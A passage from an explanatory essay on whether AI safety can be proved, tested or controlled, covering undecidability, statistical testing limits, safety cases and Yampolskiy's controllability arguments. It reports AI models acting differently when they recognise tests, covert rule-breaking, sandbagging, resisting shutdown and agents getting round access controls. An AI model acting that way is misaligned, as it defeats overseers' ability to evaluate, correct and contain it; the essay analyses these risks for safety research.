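The simplest checker of this kind refuses everything. A more useful one refuses any program whose text contains the harmful command. It would refuse the program *P* in the halting argument without finding out whether *M* halts. Alfonseca and colleagues say that, at best, people must accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But these errors can all be false alarms, in which the checker refuses a harmless program.

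Pérez-Acle studies such a checker in a setting where an AI assistant writes small programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper may use only evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. He proves what such evidence can and can't establish for three rules.

| Rule | Can evidence expose every violation? | Can evidence clear every program that complies? |
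|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

If a program must never open a safe, a record of it doing so proves a violation, but no finite record proves that it never will. If it must answer every customer, a customer who is still waiting might get an answer at the next step, and a program that has answered everyone so far may ignore the next customer. Secrecy is hard to confirm because it requires comparing what a program publishes for two different secrets. Outputs that have matched so far may differ later, and a program that seems to have stopped publishing may only be slow.

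Adding rules would not complete the gatekeeper's list. For any rulebook that never passes an unsafe program, someone can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would have passed an unsafe program. So the search never ends, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe but uncertified. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking procedure, and a longer rulebook would miss a longer program of the same kind. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit by comparing how much a formal system can describe with how much information a single case contains, and more computing power would not remove that limit.

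However, a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program, as long as it has a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Pérez-Acle gives examples already in use. The verifier for eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. With proof-carrying code, whoever submits a program must also supply a proof that it is safe, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof.

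This caution excludes some safe programs, and may exclude a larger share as programs become more complex. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude list on every possible model program with three, four and five internal states. The list admitted a program only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. It never admitted an unsafe program, but it admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. A cleverer list would admit more of the safe programs, so the theorem does not make losses this large unavoidable.

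He also tested how often the difficulty arises in practice. Of 2.2 million short programs he generated at random, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. But when he wrote programs specifically to defeat a checker, every checker designed to save time gave the wrong answer. These results are reassuring about ordinary software but much less so about an AI system that searches for weak points, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

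Pérez-Acle's paper is a single-author preprint that no journal's reviewers have endorsed, but its basic ideas are old and well established. Its main limitation for AI safety is that the forbidden operation is a definite event, such as opening a safe, while harm is much harder to define.

### Machines that always halt

If the trouble comes from programs that may run for ever, developers could build only programs that are certain to stop. Melo and colleagues propose this in a paper in *Scientific Reports*. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but they say developers should build alignment into a system's design instead of trying to establish it afterwards.

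The argument starts with the feed-forward neural network, which always halts because signals pass through a fixed number of layers. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs, and in principle someone could try them all. They would need a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and correctly returns whether the output is acceptable.

Trying every input is rarely practical. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are 2<sup>784</sup> (about 10<sup>236</sup>) possible images. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable output with a harmless one. The combined system is then aligned by construction, to the extent that the judge's verdicts are correct.

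Loops can undo the guarantee. A chatbot produces one word or part of a word at a time, and its makers cut it off after a set number of steps. But if they put it inside an agent that keeps calling it until a task is finished, the agent may never stop, even though each call does. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state, and they compare this to giving the AI a lifespan. They also suggest making the system prefer to stop, by scoring it with

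*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a cost that keeps rising with time *t* until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the safer choice, because it works whatever the system is trying to do. The score brings about a halt only if the system really pursues *U*, and getting a system to pursue the goal its designers wrote down is the alignment problem again.

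Halting leaves most of that problem unsolved, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A program that launches a missile and then stops has halted. But if a program is guaranteed to halt, someone could in principle determine whether it is acceptable by checking everything it might do. Writing the judge may be the hardest part of the proposal, since it would need to recognise every unacceptable output.

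A system that always halts may still be impossible to check in the time available. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes this objection to Melo and colleagues and compares the difficulty to chess. Because the game is finite, a computer with unlimited time could work out the best move in every position, but no real computer can examine all of the about 10<sup>44</sup> positions. He adds that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, but no algorithm can check a safety property across finite systems of every size.

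Melo and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and proposed limits to keep the checking manageable, with about 2<sup>80</sup> cases instead of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. But a million computers, each checking a billion cases a second, would still need about 38 years to check 2<sup>80</sup> cases.

Pérez-Acle proves something similar about time limits. If a program may run for only *T* steps, a gatekeeper can always determine whether it opens the safe by running it for *T* steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. No gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster in every case, because a program could run a faster gatekeeper on its own code and use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. The same goes for real computers, which have finite memories. A machine with only 100 bits of memory can be in 2<sup>100</sup> states, or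 about 10<sup>30</sup>.

### Giving up completeness

Gumbau Mezquita's main conclusion is that no verifier of a highly capable AI can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. An infallible verifier never certifies an unsafe system, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. Part of his argument relies on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. He also asserts without proof that describing the alignment of a self-improving AI requires an especially expressive logic. His paper, like Pérez-Acle's, is a preprint by a single author, who used AI models to help edit it.

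Developers still have the good option of giving up completeness. The eBPF verifier is designed to be infallible and fast, and it manages both by refusing some safe programs. An AI company could likewise refuse to run any system it could not verify. It would lose some safe systems, perhaps including the most capable ones. This policy is mathematically possible, though competitors might not make the same commercial sacrifice.

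Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves. Even if people have verified the current versions of these systems, no algorithm can determine for every one of them whether the next version will also be safe. This again follows from Rice's theorem, applied to the property of staying safe. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

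That conclusion doesn't follow. A chess program could keep revising its opening moves forever while a fixed filter that it couldn't alter blocked every illegal move. One proof about the filter would cover every version of the program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict the changes a system can make, though the system would then lose some of its capacity to improve.

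He makes a related argument against using one AI to supervise another. A supervisor that could follow everything a general AI might do would itself be a general AI, so somebody would have to verify the supervisor too, and so on without end. This is a good objection to a supervisor that has to work everything out for itself, but a weaker one if the supervised system must supply proofs, because checking a proof usually takes much less ability than finding one.

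### Whether neural networks are a kind people can analyse

No general formula shows whether steel welded together at random would carry a lorry. Bridge engineers don't need one, because they build with girders, arches and cables whose behaviour they can calculate. A designer who proposed a shape that nobody could analyse would have to change it. Similarly, a programmer who can't prove that a program is safe can often rewrite it until a proof is possible.

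An operating-system kernel is the core program that controls what all the other programs on a computer may do. In 2009, the developers of a kernel called seL4 proved that its code does what its specification requires. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because the developers wanted a proof about one program, which they had designed with the proof in mind.

Developers choose a neural network's general structure and let training adjust a vast quantity of numbers, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody arranges the result to make a proof easy. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Agarwal has shown that checking an alignment property over every possible input is NP-hard for feed-forward networks. With every known method, the time needed in the worst case grows explosively as networks get larger. For more general designs, which can carry out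 any computation, the problem is undecidable.

These are again results about the worst case, and a particular network may be easier. A network built from the function max(*x*, 0), for example, follows a linear formula within each of many regions of possible inputs, so an analyst could study it region by region. However, each region corresponds to a combination of active and inactive units, and 300 units could have as many as 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of these combinations may never occur, but the most capable models have far more than 300 units.

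Some researchers have concluded that developers should not use neural networks for the most important parts of an AI system. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that nobody can certify an AI system without a workable theory of the whole system, including its world model, which is the part that represents its surroundings. It recommends building the world model with conventional software or with explicit symbols and rules. But neural networks took over many tasks because people could not write good rules for those tasks, and a world model written by hand would face the same problem.

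*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a compromise in which a network learns first, and part of what it has learned is then translated into code that people can verify. The translated system would be less capable than the original, because some skills are hard to write down. For example, a physicist who has worked out how to steer a rocket can usually write a program to do it, but she can't write down exactly how she recognises her mother.

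Developers can also leave the network as it is and verify a boundary around it, much like the simple program that would block a self-driving car's unsafe commands. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a system in which everything an AI agent does to the outside world must pass through a small program that people have proved correct. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so it would hold even for a badly aligned agent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that such proofs could ensure that an agent works only within approved systems. These proofs have always taken a great deal of skilled labour, but the paper predicts that AI coding agents will reduce the amount needed. A boundary like this might well have stopped the agents that got around OpenAI's controls on internet access, provided it covered every route to the internet.

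The boundary can enforce only rules about definite actions. It could stop an agent from emailing anyone outside a company, but it could not check whether an email to someone inside the company was honest. *Containment Verification* lists truthfulness, deception and manipulation among the things its method can't cover. A very capable system that can talk to people might do a lot of harm without breaking any rule the boundary enforces.

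People can't currently analyse large neural networks as engineers analyse girders, mainly because the networks are very large, nobody designed their inner workings to be understood, and nobody has an exact definition of harm to check them against. Researchers may make progress on all three problems. Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle, because it applies equally to the languages in which people write verified kernels.

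### Provable safety and the world outside the proof

Some researchers want to prove AI systems safe as far as mathematics allows. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to an AGI that people can control. Unlike testing, a proof can cover infinitely many cases. Melo and colleagues support this approach and see the undecidability results as a reason to build systems from components with proven properties.

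Yudkowsky and Soares object that the assumptions behind such proofs may be false, which is already a problem for ordinary computers. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a computer whose designers have proved, from its circuit diagram, that a certain program can't change one memory cell. In an attack called rowhammer, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance alters the protected cell between them. The proof contains no mistake, but real transistors don't behave exactly like the ones in the diagram.

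Verified software has the same limits. According to *Containment Verification*, the seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works properly, and the paper's own proofs leave out hardware, timing and side channels. A side channel is an unintended way for information to escape, such as through the amount of electricity a chip uses. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) puts it, "the guarantees are only as good as the model". It is already hard to describe a computer chip accurately, and proving that an AI could safely run a company or advise a government would also require an accurate model of how people would react to it.

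The proof itself may contain an error. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that people can trust a proof only as much as they trust whoever or whatever checked it. If a program checked it, someone must check that program, and the chain typically ends with a fallible human. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned users about bugs in a piece of code because "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

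This regress rules out certainty but not a high degree of confidence, and Yampolskiy accepts that further checking makes an error less and less likely. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) similarly conclude in *Impossibility Results in AI* that impossibility theorems of the logical kind rule out 100% guarantees. Bridge engineers offer no such guarantee either, and they add extra strength to allow for mistakes.

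Developers can add something like extra strength to a proof by assuming less. They might prove that a system would remain safe even if any one of its memory cells changed at random. This protects only against the kinds of failure they have thought of, not against a physical effect missing from the model. A system much more capable than its designers might discover such an effect before they did.

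## What testing can and cannot show

Developers who can't prove that an AI system is safe can still test it many times and see whether it does any harm. A clean record is evidence of safety, and statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is. The evidence is weak when the acceptable failure rate is very low, and weaker still if the system can tell a test from real use.

### The rule of three

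Suppose a system has the same unknown chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, testers can reject any value of *p* that would have made such a run very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the largest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

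Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate of a system that has had no failures in *n* independent trials.

After 300 clean trials, testers can claim a failure rate below about 1%. To claim a rate below one in a million, they need about 3 million clean trials. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that.

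For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. The most commonly quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this isn't excessive, because 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. Engineers would need 3 billion hours of running without failure, or about 340,000 years, to confirm by testing alone that a system meets this requirement.

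Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would only cut the wait to 114 years.

They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it is found and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. But if that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to be safe enough for the ten-hour flight, and testers would need hundreds of thousands of years to find the last bug. Testing finds the common faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data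 on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. This would work very well if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions and a million inputs, and found that versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

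Butler and Finelli's result is about what testing can demonstrate, so a program may be extremely reliable even if nobody can show it in advance. The Bell company's telephone switches, which contained complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people learned this by using them. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but recognises how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability that way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

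### Why bridge engineers don't wait for collapses

The American bridge code sets a target failure rate of 2.7 in a million per year for a single girder. To confirm that rate by observation alone, engineers would have to watch about 1.1 million girders for a year without a failure. Instead, they use physics to calculate the reliability index.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why this works better for bridges than for software. Engineers in other fields have a tested theory, and they can also rely on extra strength, because they know what kind of stress would break a structure and its behaviour changes smoothly. A beam that holds 40 tonnes will hold 39, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that differs by a single character.

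The value of this earlier knowledge shows up in their mathematics. In the simplest version of their calculation, suppose engineers begin with evidence worth *b* hours of clean running, and then test a system for *t* hours without a failure. The system then has an even chance of running for at least another

*b* + *t* hours.

For engineers who know nothing beforehand, *b* = 0, so 1,000 hours of testing without a failure gives them an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one. To claim a million failure-free hours after the same test, they would need to have had good reason to expect 999,000 before it began. Bridge engineers have such reasons from physics, but AI developers do not yet have them.

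### Trials that are not independent, and tests unlike real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Testers of an AI model might write 30,000 questions and have a computer reword each one 100 times. That makes 3 million trials, but they count as only 30,000 if the model gives the same kind of answer to every version of a question. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

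Developers also keep changing their models. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. A company that retrains its model every few weeks can't simply add the old version's failure-free trials to the new version's.

The rule also assumes that tests resemble real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers seldom test it in snow, although one customer drives in snow on nearly every trip. Suppose snow occurs on one test trip in 100,000. If the makers run 10,000 test trips, there is about a 90% chance that none includes snow. To have a 95% chance of meeting a condition that occurs in a fraction *ε* of tests, they need ln(20)/*ε* tests, or about 3/*ε*, which is the rule of three again.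 For snow, that is about 300,000 trips.

Car makers can avoid this by testing somewhere snowy, because they know that snow matters. Srivastava proves that choosing tests cleverly helps very little if the dangerous inputs follow no pattern that testers could discover. AI developers are between these two cases, because they know some of the dangerous conditions, but people use general-purpose models for almost everything. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) recommends testing the whole application, with its users, rules and sensitive data, as well as the model. This makes the tests more like real use, but someone has to repeat the work for every application.

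### Models that recognise tests

Testing a car doesn't affect whether it snows, but an AI model may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. Even a very large number of trials without a failure may then provide little evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that they had trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Across a wide range of simulated situations, covert actions became about thirty times rarer, falling from 13% to 0.4% in o3. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that believing this made covert actions less common. So they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

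In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) states the general problem as a theorem. It assumes that testers see a model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that the model can respond to signs that it is in a test, and that two possible models behave alike in all the tested situations but differently in others. It follows that no test within that set can show which of the two models the testers have.

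The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro writes that the theorem isn't a universal impossibility result, and the theorem doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a model that passes every test and misbehaves elsewhere.

He illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always mark the safe route. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In the simulated real world, where guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.381%. The testers could have exposed the second agent in a few runs by removing the guardrails, but only if they had suspected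 that guardrails mattered.

Santos-Grueiro also built such a system by training a small language model to answer "refuse" when its instructions announced a test and "comply" when they announced real use. It was always right with the wording used in training, but when he reworded the instructions, it gave the right answer in only 459 of 2,880 cases. This suggests that testers can disrupt a crude switch like this one by varying the wording of their tests. The experiment doesn't show that models develop such a switch on their own, because he trained it into the model deliberately.

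There is a limit to how far a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let *I* be the amount of information that the model's input gives about whether it is in a test, and *V* the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any behaviour. Santos-Grueiro derives

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

If the input gives no information about whether the model is being tested, *I* is zero and the model must behave the same way in tests and in real use. But a one-in-a-million guarantee requires *I* to be below about half a trillionth, on a scale where a fair coin toss gives 0.69. Nobody could make tests that realistic. The model's behavior may differ much less than the formula permits, though, since the model need not use every clue in its input.

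*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) instead proposes limiting how information about testing flows inside the model. If this worked, it would make the tests more trustworthy, but developers would still have to check that a capable model couldn't reconstruct the missing information from other details.

### The Alignment Trap

Some writers conclude from problems like these that AI safety is impossible. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) begins with an apparent paradox. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but to teach a machine to be safe they would need examples covering all the rules, and so would need the list. People learn manners and law from incomplete examples, though, so the paradox shows at most that learning can't guarantee perfect behaviour. Yao supports the paradox with five barriers.

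| Barrier | Yao's claim |
|---|---|
| Geometric | Safe models take up zero volume among all possible models, so training practically never finds one |
| Computational | In the worst case, the work of checking a model grows explosively with the length of its input |
| Statistical | Nobody can collect enough examples of rare disasters to teach a model to avoid them |
| Informational | The rules of safe conduct contain more information than a model can store |
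| Dynamic | Training a model to be more capable generally makes it less safe |

The computational barrier depends on demanding zero error. A model that reads *m* bits has 2^*m* possible inputs, so if it isn't perfect, it must fail on at least a fraction 1/2^*m* of them. Yao extends the result to error rates above zero, but only to rates smaller than this fraction, and only a perfect model could meet that standard. A model that reads 40 bits has about a trillion possible inputs. If people would accept an error rate of one in a million, testers could try 3 million inputs at random and use the rule of three, however many inputs were possible.

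Yao argues for the geometric barrier by saying that a tiny change to a safe model can always make it unsafe. But a model that is safe with room to spare stays safe when its parameters change slightly, just as a bridge with extra strength survives slightly weaker steel. Such models therefore take up some volume in parameter space.

According to a further theorem, impossibility results for zero error carry over to small errors under general conditions. Its proof mistakenly treats the models that meet a looser standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. In fact, every model that fails at most once in 1,000 trials also fails at most once in 100, but not the reverse. Yao's own simulation also counts against the theorem. Of 50,000 very simple models drawn at random, 186 (0.372%) had a chance of harm below 1%, even though nobody had trained them to be safe.

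Yao also calculates how rare perfect safety is among all the yes-or-no functions a model could compute. With four bits of input there are 65,536 such functions, and he assumes only one is safe. If safety only required answering "no" to one dangerous input out of the 16 possible, half of the functions would be safe.

The statistical barrier remains even if some error is allowed. If a disaster happens once in a million cases, a learner that sees only real cases will need about a million of them to encounter it once. Learners can also use simulations, as pilots do when they practise for engine failures. That helps only as far as the simulation resembles reality, so developers still rely on the same assumption as before.

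Yao only sketches the arguments for the last two barriers. For the informational barrier, Yao doesn't count the rules, so their number can't be compared with a model's capacity. A cautious model could also ask for help when it didn't know a rule. For the dynamic barrier, Yao argues that learning broad patterns erodes the exceptions that safety requires. That may happen in some training, but Yao gives no reason to think it must always happen.

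Yao's practical argument is stronger. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second, with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe each time, would cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. A failure rate that is acceptable for an airliner may therefore be far too high for a machine that acts so often. He adds that a low average failure rate would be little comfort if the system searched for weak points. Later in the paper, he calls the results "not a declaration of impossibility" and says people can limit what AI systems do, accept some risk, or look for new methods.

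### Looking inside the model

Two models that behave alike in every test may still differ internally. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model is in a dangerous state. They couldn't get this evidence from the model's outputs alone.

Srivastava calculates how many samples would be enough to estimate a model's risk with such a probe:

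*n* = 18 ln(12/*η*) / (*γ*²*r*²),

where *r* is the error people will accept in the estimate, *η* is the chance of missing that target, and *γ* is the quality of the probe, up to 1 for a perfect one. With a perfect probe, about a million samples are enough to estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Halving the quality of the probe multiplies the number by four. For an estimate accurate to one in a million, the formula calls for about 100 trillion samples, so a probe of this kind doesn't by itself bring AI up to the standard of bridges.

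The method also assumes that researchers know how well the probe works and have samples from real use. If they train it on deliberately deceptive models, it may learn to spot features peculiar to those models and miss others. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to dependable alignment rather than a superficial habit.

### Safety cases

Developers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company might argue that its model lacks the skill to design a dangerous virus, that safeguards would block most attempts anyway, and that monitors would catch the rest. It would have to state and defend the assumptions behind each claim. The reliability engineer whose review MIRI published says that experts in a mature industry would respond to a risk as large as AI's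 by halting work and drafting thorough safety cases.

A safety case improves on a list of test scores because critics can see where its argument is weak. For example, if the case depends on the model lacking a skill, they can ask whether the model might have done badly on the test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They can also see when the claims about the safeguards and the monitors rest on the same test, so that a fault in it would undermine both.

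Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining evidence would help, but not dramatically. A company's good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a method has worked on all *n* earlier products, and engineers know nothing else about it, they should put the chance that it will work on the next one at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, or about an 8% chance of failure. The estimate assumes that the next product is similar to the others, but each new generation of AI models can do things the last one couldn't.

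### Gradual release

A company can also release a model to a few users, watch what happens, and widen access if nothing goes wrong. This addresses the worry that tests don't resemble use, because the trials are real use. It also produces trials far faster than an airline could collect flying hours. A chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would get through 3 million in about 43 minutes.

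This works only if someone notices the failures. A monitor is at best like what Pérez-Acle calls a smoke alarm, whose silence does not prove that nothing has failed. A monitor that looks for harm in ordinary conversations may also miss violations or raise false alarms.

Gradual release also assumes that early failures will be small enough to survive and that each stage will resemble the next. A model that would misuse control of a power grid may show no sign of it while helping people with homework. Companies could reduce the problem by granting new powers in small steps, but a model that behaves well while it can be switched off might still behave differently once it can't be.

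### Whether today's models are the right ones to study

In *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, Liron Shapira says most of this work studies the wrong thing. He calls it psychoanalysis, in which researchers put today's models in invented situations and look for personality quirks, or trace small parts of the models' behaviour to their inner workings. He accepts that this may help predict the next couple of generations of AI, but expects it to be useless for superintelligence.

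Shapira's reason is what he calls level separation. Physical oddities in early vacuum-tube computers affected what they did. Modern computers are so well made that people can predict a program's behaviour without thinking about electricity in transistors. Shapira expects AI to mature in the same way, until a superintelligence is so good at steering events towards its goals that the details of its construction no longer help anyone predict it.

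The comparison with computers is less exact than he suggests, because the physical details of a modern computer can still matter when someone is looking for a weakness, as in the rowhammer attack. More importantly, an AI's skill at reaching goals doesn't determine which goals it has. Two superintelligences might be equally good at steering events but steer them in opposite directions. Their goals would presumably come from how people had trained them, and researchers can study how training shapes goals in current models.

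Shapira could reply that what researchers learn from testing current models may not carry over to a far more capable system. He would be right that a good result today is weak evidence about superintelligence, but a bad result is more informative. If developers can't tell whether a current model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, they have little reason to trust the same method with a model that is better at recognising tests.

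## Whether people can control a more capable system

Developers who can't prove or test that a system is safe might still run it if they could correct it or switch it off when something went wrong. Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that nobody could keep this power over a superintelligence. He developed the case in a journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which contains several arguments that vary widely in strength.

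### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" The car's response depends on the kind of control the passenger has.

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop |
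| Delegated | Waits for no order, and stops at a gym because it calculates that a workout would do the passenger good |

Explicit control leaves people in charge but doesn't protect them from their own bad orders, while delegated control puts the machine in charge. Yampolskiy thinks the other two kinds trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either, and he concludes that humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both".

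The car example doesn't fit this trade-off very well. Yampolskiy also writes that more autonomy means less safety, yet the car with the least autonomy stops in the middle of a motorway. A car that waits for the hard shoulder is safer and still does what the passenger asked. The trade-off arises only when the car's judgement differs from the passenger's wishes, as in the gym example.

The same car could also respond differently to different orders, choosing the route itself but always obeying "stop". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can have control at several levels, and can lose it at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. For example, a passenger who no longer steers may still choose the destination.

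Yampolskiy accepts a compromise in which developers would give up some capability in return for some control. He says the result could be very beneficial and carry only a limited risk, but he expects control to shrink as capability grows.

Yampolskiy is harshest about delegated control. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown into better people. Yampolskiy objects that such an AI would serve an imaginary future humanity, whose values people today might reject. This is a reasonable worry, because people can't easily check a machine against wishes they don't yet have. He also argues that any superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since it would otherwise be of little use. That doesn't follow, since a doctor who wants her patient to recover as much as the patient does is still useful for her medical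 knowledge.

### An order to disobey

Yampolskiy offers a proof that explicit control can never be complete. Suppose someone orders an explicitly controlled AI to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told. Either way, he says, it violates the order and nobody controls it. He modelled the argument on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false".

Write *C*(*x*) for "the system complies with order *x*", and let *D* be the order "Do not comply with this order". Then

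*C*(*D*) ⟺ ¬*C*(*D*),

where ⟺ means "exactly when". This is a contradiction, so no behaviour could count as complying with *D*. The contradiction comes from the order, and a better or worse machine would make no difference to it. "Disobey my next order" causes no trouble, because the system can simply ignore the next order. Even "Disobey my orders" is paradoxical only if it covers itself.

The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledges that this result establishes little. It lists the result as proven "under degenerate conditions" and notes that the proof holds for any sufficiently complex agent, including a person. It holds even for a person trying to control himself. A recruit can't follow the order "Disobey!", but armies still function. The survey leaves the other three kinds of control as open questions.

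The proof shows that every system has some order it can't obey. Practical control requires only that a system obey the orders that matter, such as "stop", "undo that" and "ask me before you spend any money". These orders aren't paradoxical, because none of them refers to whether it is obeyed. Designers could have the system respond to a paradoxical order with an error message and continue working.

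A better reason to doubt that a superintelligence would obey "stop" is that it may resist being switched off, since staying on helps with almost any goal. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that researchers have found ways to prevent this resistance under some assumptions about the system, and cases where nobody can prevent it under others. The question is therefore open, and the paradox doesn't help settle it.

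Yampolskiy also argues that if an AI resists control by malicious users, the rest of us lose control of it too, and if it doesn't resist them, it is unsafe. But there is no contradiction in a system that obeys some people and not others. A car key, for example, lets the owner drive and keeps out most thieves. The difficulty is making the lock good enough, because thieves do steal car keys, and a superintelligence would need a far better lock than a car does.

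### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy complains that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable, so he places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that control is possible. He would prefer a constructive proof, one that shows how to achieve control. He says the only definitive way to refute him is to prove mathematically that AI safety is at least theoretically possible.

The claim that control is impossible also needs proof, and the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't supply one. Yudkowsky, who wants people to study the problem closely before they declare it impossible, said a proof of impossibility would have to show that two things can't be done with a low total chance of failure: building an AI that rewrites itself many times while its goals stay knowably stable, and tying the AI's decisions to the results its programmers intended. An argument that rules out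 only guaranteed success would not meet this standard, and the order to disobey is irrelevant to both requirements.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, doubts that the lack of a solution so far is much evidence that control is impossible. He thinks clearly stated problems about algorithms usually turn out to be either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, and that early failures reveal little about which. He adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it would help developers agree not to build dangerous systems.

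The Romans built stone arches, some of which still stand, more than a thousand years before anyone had a mathematical theory of the arch. Each standing bridge proved that it could be built. Builders could survive a collapse and try again, but a developer who used the same method to find out whether people can control a superintelligence would have to switch one on, and might not be able to try again if control failed.

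Whether someone must first prove that AI can be controlled depends on what the proof would permit. A researcher looking for a method of control doesn't have to prove beforehand that she will find it, any more than a cancer researcher does. A company about to build a superintelligence does owe strong evidence of safety to the people it might kill, just as the owner of a new bridge must satisfy the authorities before opening it. Yampolskiy's argument therefore works well against building a superintelligence, but not against researching how to control one. Even he, the person who best fits the bridge comparison, seems to agree about the researcher, since he asks for more funding for safety work and says people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

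Yampolskiy made a bolder claim in a podcast interview that *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises. He compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. But not every bug causes a catastrophe, and engineers can add safeguards that work when other parts fail. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break the well-tested law of conservation of energy, and the comparison needs a similar law about control.

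### The gap in ability

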